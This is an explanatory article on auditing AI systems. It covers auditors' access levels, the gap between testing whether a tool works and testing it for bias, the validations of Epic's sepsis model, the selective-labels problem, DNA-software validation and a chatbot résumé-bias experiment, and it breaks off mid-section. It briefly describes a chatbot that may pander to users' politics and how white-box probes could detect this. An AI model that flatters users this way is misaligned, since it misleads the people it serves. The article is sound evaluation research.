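# The black-box problem in AI auditing: testing whether a system works, and whether it is biased, without being able to rebuild it

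## What an AI audit is and what auditors are allowed to see

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system against stated expectations, such as a law or the seller's promises. Companies audit their own systems and hire other firms to audit them. Journalists, academics, non-profits and regulators also audit other organizations' systems, but those outside government usually have no access to the training data, code or model. At best, they can give the system inputs and observe its outputs, which is why people in the field call it a black box.

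Suppose a non-profit hears complaints from job seekers about a tool that a large employer uses to screen applications. The tool reads a résumé, gives it a score between 0 and 1, and rejects everyone below a cutoff. The non-profit wants to know whether the tool is fair, but it has neither the tool nor the résumés the vendor used to build it. With some effort, it may learn how many men and women applied and how many of each got an interview, and compare the two interview rates. It is much harder to find out whether the people who got interviews were the better candidates, because the employer does not publish how its hires turned out and nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. So the non-profit may report that the tool treats men and women alike without knowing whether it does anything useful, since a tool that scored résumés at random could also give men and women equal interview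 rates.

### How a model comes about

A model here is a mathematical function that turns an input (the résumé) into an output (the score). Developers choose the function's general form but don't write out its rule by hand. The form has anywhere from a handful to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a program adjusts them until the outputs fit a collection of examples, called the training data. In a tool like this one, each example has a label, the answer the model should learn to give.

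What the model learns depends on how the vendor labels past applicants. If the label is whether a recruiter invited the applicant to interview, the model learns to imitate recruiters, including their mistakes. The vendor might instead use supervisors' ratings after a year in the job, in which case the model learns to predict those ratings, using data only from people who were hired. The vendor could describe both models the same way in a brochure.

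The training pipeline is the full sequence that produces the model: the data, the labels, the cleaning and processing, the code and the settings. It includes the objective function, the formula that defines what counts as a good output. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an example from Facebook. Around 2017, an objective function behind the News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", and the feed began to amplify emotional content. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Someone who could see only the feed would have struggled to trace the change to one number in a formula.

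The finished system is often more than one model. In a hiring example from Cen and Alur, the software sorts applicants into job categories, runs a different algorithm for each category, and then applies a cutoff to the score. The cutoff matters to an auditor because the same model can pass a fairness test at one cutoff and fail it at another.

### Audits and auditors

Definitions of an audit differ mainly in how much independence they require. Cen and Alur define an audit as a systematic evaluation against predetermined criteria, whoever conducts it. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define it as an independent assessment of a specific target, done for accountability. Their definition excludes papers that study fairness in the abstract, but includes work by a company's own team if that team is separate from the engineers who built the system. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing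 AI Behavior*, prefers "evaluation" or "assurance" when a product team examines its own work.

Diakopoulos also quotes a definition from a 2026 MIT Press book by the Marquand House Collective: "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to a system. The word "claims" is useful because an examination that measures only bias doesn't test the core claim behind a hiring tool, which is that it finds people who will do the job well.

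An internal auditor works for the company being audited. A contracted auditor works for an outside firm, which the company hires under an agreement that sets the scope of the audit. A third-party auditor has no contract with the company and no duty to it. This group includes journalists, non-profits and regulators. The literature doesn't name these groups consistently. Cen and Alur call the hired firm "external", whereas Birhane and colleagues call it "internal" and reserve "external" for auditors with no contract.

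The most independent auditors tend to have the least access. Companies usually select and pay their contracted auditors, as Birhane and colleagues point out, which is a conflict of interest. But the contract does give these auditors some access. Third-party auditors choose their own targets and methods, typically struggle to get the information they need, and may face retaliation or attacks on their methods once they publish. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the access that each group typically has. Internal teams can look inside the model, while outside researchers and civil society can only probe it with inputs. Regulators have more access than the researchers because they can review documents and logs.

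### Levels of access

The usual terms for access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to AI and adds a new category, "outside-the-box". The right-hand column below applies the paper's levels to the hiring tool.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could do with the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
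| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Submit one résumé twice under different names and compare the results |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well, such as the probabilities behind an output | See how close a rejected applicant came, where the tool normally shows only "reject" |
| White-box | Weights, activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes for an input) and the ability to train the model further | Check whether the activations give away an applicant's sex when the résumé does not state it |
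| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, details of use, the developer's own test results | Find out whose résumés the vendor used and what the labels were |

Black-box, grey-box and white-box access are increasing levels of access to the model itself, while outside-the-box access is a separate category that covers material such as training data, documentation and the vendor's own test results. An auditor can therefore have every weight of the model but no way to examine its training data, or a full set of documents but no way to run the model even once. For judging whether a tool works, the vendor's test results could well be more useful than the weights.

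Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of white-box access with a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model can collect conversations and look for pandering, but one who can also see its activations can train a simple classifier to guess from them whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander, which is stronger evidence than any number of conversations without pandering. In general, a finite number of queries can prove that a fault exists but cannot, without further assumptions, prove that none does.

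Not everyone accepts the conclusion in that paper's title. Google, lobbying over the draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Cen and Alur defend black-box access more carefully. They argue that the same training data or code can lead to many different models, so only the trained model provides firm evidence about the system people actually face. They want every auditor to have at least black-box access, but they agree with Casper and colleagues that it will often be too little, for instance when a court needs to know what the developers intended.

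Many third-party auditors lack even the minimum access. The non-profit in the example can send résumés to the tool only by applying for real jobs, and it never sees a score. Companies restrict access to protect trade secrets, security, and the privacy of the people in the data. Even invited auditors have not always had much more access. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote that, as far as the public knew, the outside auditors invited by developers of the most advanced models were working mainly with black-box access and some documentation.

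### Functionality and bias

Functionality means that a system does the task it is sold or used for well enough to justify that use. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that scholars, the press and policymakers tend to skip this question and go straight to ethics. In hiring, the question is much older than AI. Psychologists who study personnel selection use the term validity for the degree to which a score measures or predicts what its makers say it does. Federal guidelines from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) accept, as one kind of evidence of validity, data showing that a selection procedure predicts, or correlates significantly with, important elements of job performance. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former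 chair of the commission, asks the same question about AI screeners: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

Auditors measure bias as a systematic difference between groups of people in a system's decisions or in its errors. Measures based on decisions need very different data from measures based on errors. The numbers here are invented.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 300 |
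| Applicants whom the tool advances | 100 | 66 |
| Selection rate | 25% | 22% |
| Applicants who would do the job well | 100 | 75 |
| Good applicants whom the tool rejects | 40 | 45 |
| Share of good applicants whom the tool rejects | 40% | 60% |

The top three rows are enough to compare selection rates. The standard summary is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest. For women here it is 22 ÷ 25, or 0.88. Anyone with the counts can calculate it without knowing who deserved an interview.

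The best-known standard for the ratio is the four-fifths rule in the 1978 guidelines. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the legal term for a practice that falls harder on one group. The tool in the table would pass. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact generally has to show that the procedure is valid. If the hiring process as a whole shows no adverse impact, the agencies do not usually expect the employer to validate its parts.

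In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that these guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind them, with final action projected for November 2026. Rescinding them would leave Title VII in place, along with private plaintiffs' right to sue under it. The arithmetic is also used outside the guidelines, in the impact ratios that New York City's law on hiring tools relies on.

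The bottom three rows of the table belong to the other family, which compares error rates. Rejecting someone who would have done well is a false negative, and this tool rejects 60% of the women who would have done well and 40% of the men. An auditor could not detect this from the selection rates alone. But to fill in those rows, the auditor needs ground truth, which is the correct answer or actual outcome to check an output against. Much of it is missing in hiring because an employer sees how the people it hired perform but never sees how the others would have done, and this tool rejects 534 of the 700 applicants.

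Ground truth does not settle every argument either. Vadlamani and colleagues discuss the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities that disadvantaged Black defendants in the tool's false positives, the people wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score went with about the same chance of reoffending in each group. Both sides used the same data, including outcomes, but chose different measures.

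### Three meanings of "reproducing" a system

An auditor who complains of being unable to reproduce an AI system may have any of three different acts in mind.

Retraining, or rebuilding, a model means producing a new copy of it from the data, labels, code and settings. This requires nearly everything in the outside-the-box category. Cen and Alur observe that the stronger an auditor's access, the closer the auditor comes to being able to retrain the model, which helps explain why companies guard their pipelines. Retraining would test the vendor's account of how it made the tool, but even an honest attempt can produce a model that decides many individual cases differently.

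Re-running means giving the existing model the same inputs again and comparing the outputs with the record. The auditor doesn't need the training data, only the right version of the model or someone willing to run it. For the hiring tool, re-running would show whether the scores in the employer's files came from the model the vendor now presents. It would not show whether the scores were any good, because a model can give the same wrong score every time.

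To check results on new cases, an auditor obtains the model's scores for people who were not in its training data and compares those scores with what happened later. The auditor can do this without the model's code or weights. Access to the training data would help, because without it the auditor may have to rely on the vendor's claim that the cases are new.

How well a third-party auditor can test whether a system works depends on what the test requires. If it requires retraining the system, almost no outsider will ever be able to do it. If scores and outcomes for new cases are enough, the vendor's secrets matter much less, and the auditor's main difficulty is getting the scores and performance reviews from the employer.

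## How to test whether a system works

Before testing whether a system works, an auditor has to define "working." Raji and colleagues considered three definitions and found problems with all of them. Fitness for the intended use is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. Meeting the vendor's claims is also incomplete, because a vendor can promise less than the job requires. Meeting the expectations of everyone with a stake in the system is too broad. People also expect a system to be fair, for example, so the definition would cover much of AI ethics.

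So they worked from failures. They took a repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies that journalism professionals had compiled, and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a supposedly AI or data-driven technology had failed and caused the reported harm. They tagged each case with what had gone wrong and merged the tags until four families remained:

- Some systems attempt an impossible task. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper that claimed to infer criminality from people's faces "with no racial bias". Critics replied that the only plausible link between appearance and criminality is bias in the category of "criminal" itself.
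- Engineering failures come from bad choices or bad execution while building the system. Idaho created a formula in 2011 to set Medicaid assistance limits for people with disabilities. Its developers had to throw out two-thirds of their historical records because of entry errors and figures that made no sense, and they built the formula on what was left.
- Post-deployment failures appear when a system meets conditions that its designers didn't plan for. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photos in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches, which made false matches much more likely.
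- In communication failures, the seller misstates what the product does. The startup ScaleFactor advertised AI that could replace accountants for small businesses. According to former employees, dozens of human accountants did most of the work.

These cases don't show how often AI systems fail, because the repository includes a case only if someone noticed the harm and reported it. They are more useful for deciding how to examine a system. An auditor can reject an impossible task from its description alone, but catching ScaleFactor required people who knew who was doing the bookkeeping. The way to find the other two kinds of failure is to test the system on real cases.

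### From a claim to a result

The test starts from a claim that data could contradict, such as "applicants who score above 0.7 get better performance ratings after a year than those who score below it". "Helps recruiters find talent" is too vague for any result to contradict. If the vendor offers only claims that vague, the auditor has to write a testable one, preferably before seeing any results.

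Next, the auditor needs cases like the ones the system handles in real use. Either a complete run of consecutive cases or a random sample is good, because anyone who picks cases by hand can pick easy ones. The vendor also shouldn't know the cases in advance. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel scandal as an example of a company engineering its product to do well on the test.

For each case, the auditor then collects the system's output, either by running the system or by retrieving the output stored at the time. The auditor also needs a ground truth to compare each output with. Establishing the ground truth tends to involve the most judgment, because someone has to define a good employee, or a disease, and apply that definition to every case in the same way.

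Finally, a test should compare the system with a baseline, such as chance, a simple rule or the people who do the job now. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its machine translation from Chinese to English was as accurate as human translation. As Raji and colleagues recount, outside researchers found that it fell short when they considered the surrounding sentences or compared it with expert translators. Microsoft's result had depended on its baseline and its choice of cases.

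### Four measures

A hospital might use a tool that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis for whom the tool raises an alert. Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are correct. Lowering the alert threshold catches more of the sick patients but usually adds false alerts, so sensitivity goes up and precision goes down. Customers therefore need both figures from the vendor to judge how well the tool works.

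The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 7, 3 and 1. Matching each patient with sepsis to each patient without it gives six pairs. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1 and coin-flipping gives 0.5. An AUC of 0.63 means that the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 63% of pairs, not that the system is right about 63% of patients.

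Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. If a tool gives a group of patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20% of them should develop it. A tool can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Halving every risk estimate, for example, would leave the AUC unchanged because the AUC depends only on how patients are ranked.

### What the test does not require

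An auditor with a score and an outcome for each of several thousand patients can calculate sensitivity, precision and the AUC without the training data, the weights, or any knowledge of what kind of system produced the scores. The auditor can also measure calibration if the scores represent probabilities.

Sometimes the auditor does need more, for example when test cases may have leaked into the training data. A model can do very well on cases it was trained on and badly on everything else, and the surest way to rule this out is to look at the training data. If that isn't possible, the auditor can use cases that are more recent than the model, or cases from an organization that supplied none of the training data.

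Testing a system from the outside can reveal a failure without explaining it. In Idaho, people could see that their assistance had suddenly dropped, but the state called the formula a trade secret, and the bad data came to light only after a court ordered disclosure.

Inside information also helps predict how a system will behave elsewhere. A test result applies to the place and period its cases came from. An auditor who knows whose data trained the model can make a better guess about how it will perform on a different population, but testing it on that population is better still. Testing is also better than guessing about later years, so Vadlamani and colleagues define a functional audit as a check on whether a system continues to perform as intended after deployment.

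### Testing Epic's sepsis model from hospital records

The best-known test of this kind concerns a sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose medical record software runs in more than half of US hospitals. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It reads a patient's record every 15 or 20 minutes and produces a score from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its documentation.

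In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's model. They studied about 38,500 hospitalizations of 27,700 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The hospital had been running the model, so the scores were available. Epic had developed the model with data from three other organizations, so the Michigan records had not been used to build it.

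The University of Michigan team needed a ground truth for who had sepsis and when it began. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team instead used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). By that definition, 2,552 of the hospitalizations involved sepsis, and the AUC was 0.63.

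The team also checked the alerts at a score of 6, the hospital's threshold. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the results as a sensitivity of 33% and a precision of 12%. For every 1,000 hospitalizations, they work out roughly like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
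| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 22 ÷ 66, so the tool would miss two-thirds of sepsis cases. Precision is 22 ÷ 181, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Whether this counts as working depends on the baseline. Overall accuracy is misleading for a rare condition: a tool that never raised an alert would be right about 934 patients in 1,000, while Epic's model was right about 797. A tool that raised 181 alerts at random would catch about 12 of the 66 cases, so the model's 22 is better than chance. The comparison that matters most to a hospital is with its own clinicians. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about 5 per 1,000 hospitalizations or one for every 38 alerts. Epic's spokesperson cited the same 183 patients to TechTarget as people whom the hospital might otherwise have missed. The two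 sides disagreed about whether finding them justified the number of alerts.

Epic also objected that the hospital had chosen a low threshold and that the study ignored the tuning a hospital should do before deployment. The threshold was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher one would probably have improved precision, but it could not have raised the sensitivity of 33% or changed the AUC of 0.63. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes this version as a regression model with static coefficients, which seems to leave little to tune except the threshold. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed on what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Both AUCs could therefore be calculated correctly, but one based on dating sepsis to the moment a clinician acts on it is of little use to a hospital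 that wants early warning.

Epic also disputed the claim that the model was secret, saying that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and inputs. The test didn't require seeing either, but it did require tens of thousands of patient records, which the researchers could use because they worked at the hospital. A non-profit with no ties to a hospital could not have run the same test.

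### The same scores, counted differently

A second Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), found a deeper problem, again without examining the model's internals. It used 77,582 hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020. The scores already existed, so the team "only had to pull the data", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). For each hospitalization, the team took the highest score up to a cutoff time, then varied the cutoff.

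| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The likely explanation is that clinicians who suspect sepsis order blood cultures or antibiotics, the orders go into the record, and the model's score rises. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. A model that uses those orders can look accurate by flagging patients whom clinicians already suspect of having sepsis. Some of the drop would probably occur with any model, because early scores use less data, but an AUC of 0.47 is no better than chance.

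An outsider who had read only Epic's documentation would not have expected this. An auditor with only the weights could have seen that the model used antibiotic orders, but would still have needed data on when hospitals placed those orders to find out how much of the model's accuracy came from them.

### Other hospitals and a new version

The first version also did badly elsewhere, though its performance varied by hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on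 hospital factors*.

Precision depends on how common the condition is, so it would vary between hospitals even if the model ranked patients equally well in all of them. With Michigan's sensitivity of 33% and specificity of 83% (the share of patients without sepsis who get no alert), precision would rise from 12% to about 33% in a ward where one patient in five had sepsis.

These results are for the first version of Epic's model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different kind of model and lets hospitals adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version, running silently at the same sites, had an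 AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90, so the sharp drop that Kamran and colleagues found did not recur. As of August 2025, Epic said that 95 health care organizations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

False alerts remain a problem. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, precision was between 13% and 26%. The score needed to reach that sensitivity ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get a very different sensitivity. The study also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within their first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises that scores are unreliable at that point. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan,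 and the AUC doesn't reflect the tool's failure to give them a usable early warning.

Results also depend on whether the test evaluates each hospitalization or each prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the unadjusted second version on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, a hospital system in the Boston area. Using the peak score from each hospitalization, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each hourly score, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

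They argue that the peak-score method overstates the model's performance. For patients who developed sepsis, it used the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, which discards their earlier false alerts. Patients who didn't develop sepsis usually had much shorter stays, so the model had fewer chances to raise a false alert about them. Hourly figures also depend on the analyst's choices, such as the eight-hour window. The four-site study got 0.75 to 0.85 with its own version of this method and a 12-hour window. Do et al. (2026) found that, for intensive care prediction models more generally, the same model gave markedly different results on the same data depending on the evaluation strategy. An auditor who doesn't fix the strategy in advance could therefore reach very different verdicts from the same records.

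### What records cannot show

The sepsis tests had a great advantage because the model doesn't turn anyone away. Patients stay in the hospital whatever their score, and the hospital records what happens to them. When a tool helps decide who gets a job, a loan or bail, testers can't see how the people who were refused would have done.

In the invented hiring example from the previous section, the tool advanced 166 of 700 applicants, and 90 of those 166 would do the job well. Suppose the employer hires all 166 and shares their performance reviews with an auditor. Precision is then 90 ÷ 166, or 54%. But if 54% of all the applicants could have done the job well, choosing at random would have worked just as well, and the auditor can't tell whether that is the case. The reviews are also consistent with any sensitivity from 14% (90 ÷ 624), if all 534 rejected applicants would have done well, to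 100%, if none would have.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that it arises because the evaluation data come from the same decision process that the new system is supposed to improve. He discusses work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who developed methods for estimating the usual metrics in this situation and tried them on a real criminal justice case. Statistics can narrow the range between the extremes, but only with assumptions about the people whose outcomes are missing. The employer could get actual data by hiring a random sample of the applicants the tool rejects, but this would be expensive, and an outside auditor can't order it.

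Even when the records include every patient, acting on a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose a sepsis alert prompts a nurse to call a doctor, who treats the infection before the patient's organs begin to fail. The patient never meets the criteria for sepsis, so the record shows a false alert. Alerts can also make a system look more accurate than it is. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used in 2026 requires a culture order and antibiotics as evidence of a suspected infection, so an alert that leads a doctor to order both can help the patient qualify as a sepsis case. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, but argue that the effect was probably small because all four sites had already used alerts from the old version and sepsis rates didn't change. The study also could not count patients with sepsis who never received cultures and antibiotics,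 the patients whom a warning would have helped most.

Running a system silently avoids the first two errors. At Tufts, the model produced scores that no clinician saw, so they could not affect treatment. This is only possible before a hospital starts to rely on the tool. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently, but their hospitals were using the alerts to care for patients.

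### A required test with no pass mark

Forensic DNA laboratories have neither of these problems, because they can create their own ground truth by mixing DNA from known donors. US laboratories must also test their software before using it in criminal cases. So one would expect functionality testing to go well here.

Probabilistic genotyping software analyzes samples that may contain DNA from several people. It produces a likelihood ratio, which expresses how much more probable the DNA evidence is if a particular person contributed to the sample than if that person did not. ASB 018, a standard from 2020, sets out what laboratories' tests of the software must include. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) examined five laboratory reports on STRmix, one of the two leading programs. They concluded that all five could count as compliant when every requirement was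 read in the most permissive way, but that all five fell short of what the standard was meant to achieve.

The standard defines validation in terms of "predetermined specifications" but does not require a laboratory to write any down. In the Maryland State Police's tests, the false positive rate reached 1.3% and the false negative rate 16%, and the laboratory reported that the software had performed "as expected". No figure had been set beforehand, so it is hard to see what result would have counted as a failure.

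The choice of cases was also weak. In all five reports, the accuracy experiments used only samples from one person, which are among the easiest. For mixtures of five people, Maryland tested 17 samples and a New York City laboratory tested 40, and neither explained why it had tested enough.

Some of the tests also left out the human part of the system. Before running the software, an analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to the sample, and a wrong estimate can change the result greatly. In New York, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of the 40 five-person samples, and several of the false negatives occurred in mixtures like these. Maryland and the Palm Beach sheriff's laboratory gave the software the true number, which analysts don't have in real cases, so their tests didn't measure how well the software works with an analyst's estimate.

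None of the laboratories used the errors it found to rule out particular kinds of samples. One New York report described its false positives as "not a failure of STRmix".

Jin and colleagues expect that about a hundred such reports exist, but the public repository they searched held only these five. Three of the five are older than the standard, and only Maryland's claims to comply with it. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve such software. Their study is good evidence of what the standard allows but weaker evidence of what most laboratories do, and it doesn't show that STRmix is unreliable.

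Judges rely on the standard, so what it allows matters. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favor of admitting the software's results. In two other federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. A defendant can make that argument only if the laboratory has set such a range, and the standard doesn't explicitly require laboratories to set one.

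## Why test functionality before bias, and the case against that order

The DNA laboratories at least had to test whether their software worked. In many other fields, people who examine an AI system assume it works and ask only whether it is fair. Raji and colleagues call this the functionality assumption. They expected it from sellers but also found it among critics. AI ethics guidelines address the risk of bad actors misusing a capable system, but seldom the possibility that the system doesn't do what its seller promised. Policymakers debate whether rejected borrowers should get an explanation that helps them do better next time, but such an explanation is useful only if the model's decisions made sense. Audits of hiring tools check the four-fifths rule and rarely mention validation.

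The US Food and Drug Administration is one exception, as its guidelines for AI in medical devices heavily emphasize performance. Some of the paper's 2022 examples involve language models now long out of date, but its point about audits doesn't depend on how good the best models are.

### The argument for testing functionality first

People can argue about whether a working product's benefits outweigh its harms, but a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh, so Raji and colleagues conclude that it doesn't deserve its place on the market. Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the people accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. An agency might try to defend some false accusations by pointing to the real fraud it caught. New York's transit authority had no such defense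 for a facial recognition pilot with a reported error rate of 100%, which would also be the same for every group, but it went ahead with the program anyway.

This premise is clear in extreme cases and less clear in others. Epic's first sepsis model found some patients whom clinicians might have missed, so a hospital still had to weigh that benefit against the false alerts. Even a useless tool can have some benefit. An employer with 1,000 applicants and time for 500 interviews has to reject half of them somehow, and a lottery is cheap and free of any recruiter's prejudices. But the employer could hold a lottery without paying a vendor or telling rejected applicants that an AI had assessed them.

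Another argument for testing functionality first is that many fairness measures compare scores or decisions with some notion of the right answer, so they are only as good as that answer. Research on the trade-off between accuracy and fairness usually assumes that the model was accurate before fairness constraints were added and that its labels measured the right thing. Raji and colleagues mention a technique by Feldman and colleagues that removes the gap in outcomes between groups while preserving people's rank order. It would preserve that order even if the order was meaningless.

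*Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2022) traces much of the technical work on fairness to the principle of fair contests, a view of equal opportunity in which the most qualified person wins and traits such as race and gender don't count. A tool that ignores race and gender but also ignores qualifications meets only half of that principle.

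Finally, a useless tool can pass a bias test. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996), in *Bias in Computer Systems*, call a system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, so a credit system with random glitches is prone to error but not biased. They also describe a systematic failure that involved no bias, and a bias audit would have missed it. In the Gulf War, a software error made the US Patriot missile's estimate of an incoming missile's position less accurate the longer the system ran, and contributed to the deaths of at least 28 Americans.

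### A tool that picks at random

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for a job, and a tool advances 500 of the 1,000 at random. On average, it advances half of any group, including men, women and people who would do the job well. The table gives the average results for two invented pools of applicants, each with 300 people who would do the job well. In pool A, they make up 30% of both the men and the women. In pool B, they make up 20% of the men and 45% of the women, perhaps because the job ad reached men and women through different websites.

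| | Pool A: men | Pool A: women | Pool B: men | Pool B: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 600 | 400 |
| Would do the job well | 180 | 120 | 120 | 180 |
| Advanced | 300 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Advanced and would do the job well | 90 | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| False negative rate (good applicants rejected) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate (other applicants advanced) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
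| Precision | 30% | 30% | 20% | 45% |

The impact ratio is 50 ÷ 50, or 1.00, in both pools. The groups also have equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates, which researchers call equalized odds. These results hold on average for any applicants, because the draw ignores everything about them. In pool A precision is equal too, so the tool passes every bias test in the table, including those that need ground truth.

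In pool B, precision is 20% for men and 45% for women, so an auditor who relied on that measure would report a disparity. But the tool is still the same lottery. Because it selects at random, its precision for each group is that group's base rate, the share of applicants who would do the job well. Whether the lottery passes this test therefore depends only on who applied.

Pool B also shows that the impact ratio can be misleading about a tool that works. A tool that advanced exactly the 300 applicants who would do the job well would select 20% of the men and 45% of the women. Its impact ratio would be 0.44, far below the four-fifths threshold, while the lottery's is 1.00, so someone choosing between them by impact ratio alone would pick the lottery. The gap in selection rates could still matter, for instance if the employer's idea of doing the job well is biased.

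Real draws vary around these averages. With 1,000 applicants, the lottery's impact ratio would fall below 0.8 in fewer than one draw in a thousand. With 12 men, 8 women and 10 places, it would fall below 0.8 in about 65% of draws, because the lottery passes only if it advances exactly six men and four women. A useless tool therefore passes reliably only when it handles a lot of people, as widely used products do.

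A functionality test would catch the lottery in either pool, because the lottery's overall precision is 150 ÷ 500, or 30%, the same as the share of good applicants in the whole pool.

### Testing chatbots for bias, then for competence

Few real products make decisions purely at random, so it matters whether a system that people use can look fair because it judges badly. One researcher tested this on the free versions of eight platforms available in 2025: ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Le Chat. Some offered both a fast model and a slower "thinking" model, so the test covered 13 versions.

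The first experiment was a conventional bias test. The researcher wrote three fictitious résumés, each for a different job: a strong one for a finance director, a decent one for an HR manager and a weak one for a senior vice president in a fraud department. Three experienced recruiters ranked the résumés' fit in the intended order. The researcher submitted each résumé under 18 names, chosen to suggest a Black, Hispanic or White man or woman, and also with no name. The chatbots rated every version from 1 to 100 as a candidate for interview. The researcher ran three rounds, with a new chat for each rating.

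The biases had no consistent direction. Gemini's fast model rated the weak résumé 8 to 24 points lower when it had a name from any of the six groups. Le Chat's fast model rated White men about 6 points lower for the HR job. Grok 3 appeared unbiased on the finance and HR résumés, where its average rating for each of the six groups matched its rating for the nameless version to the first decimal place.

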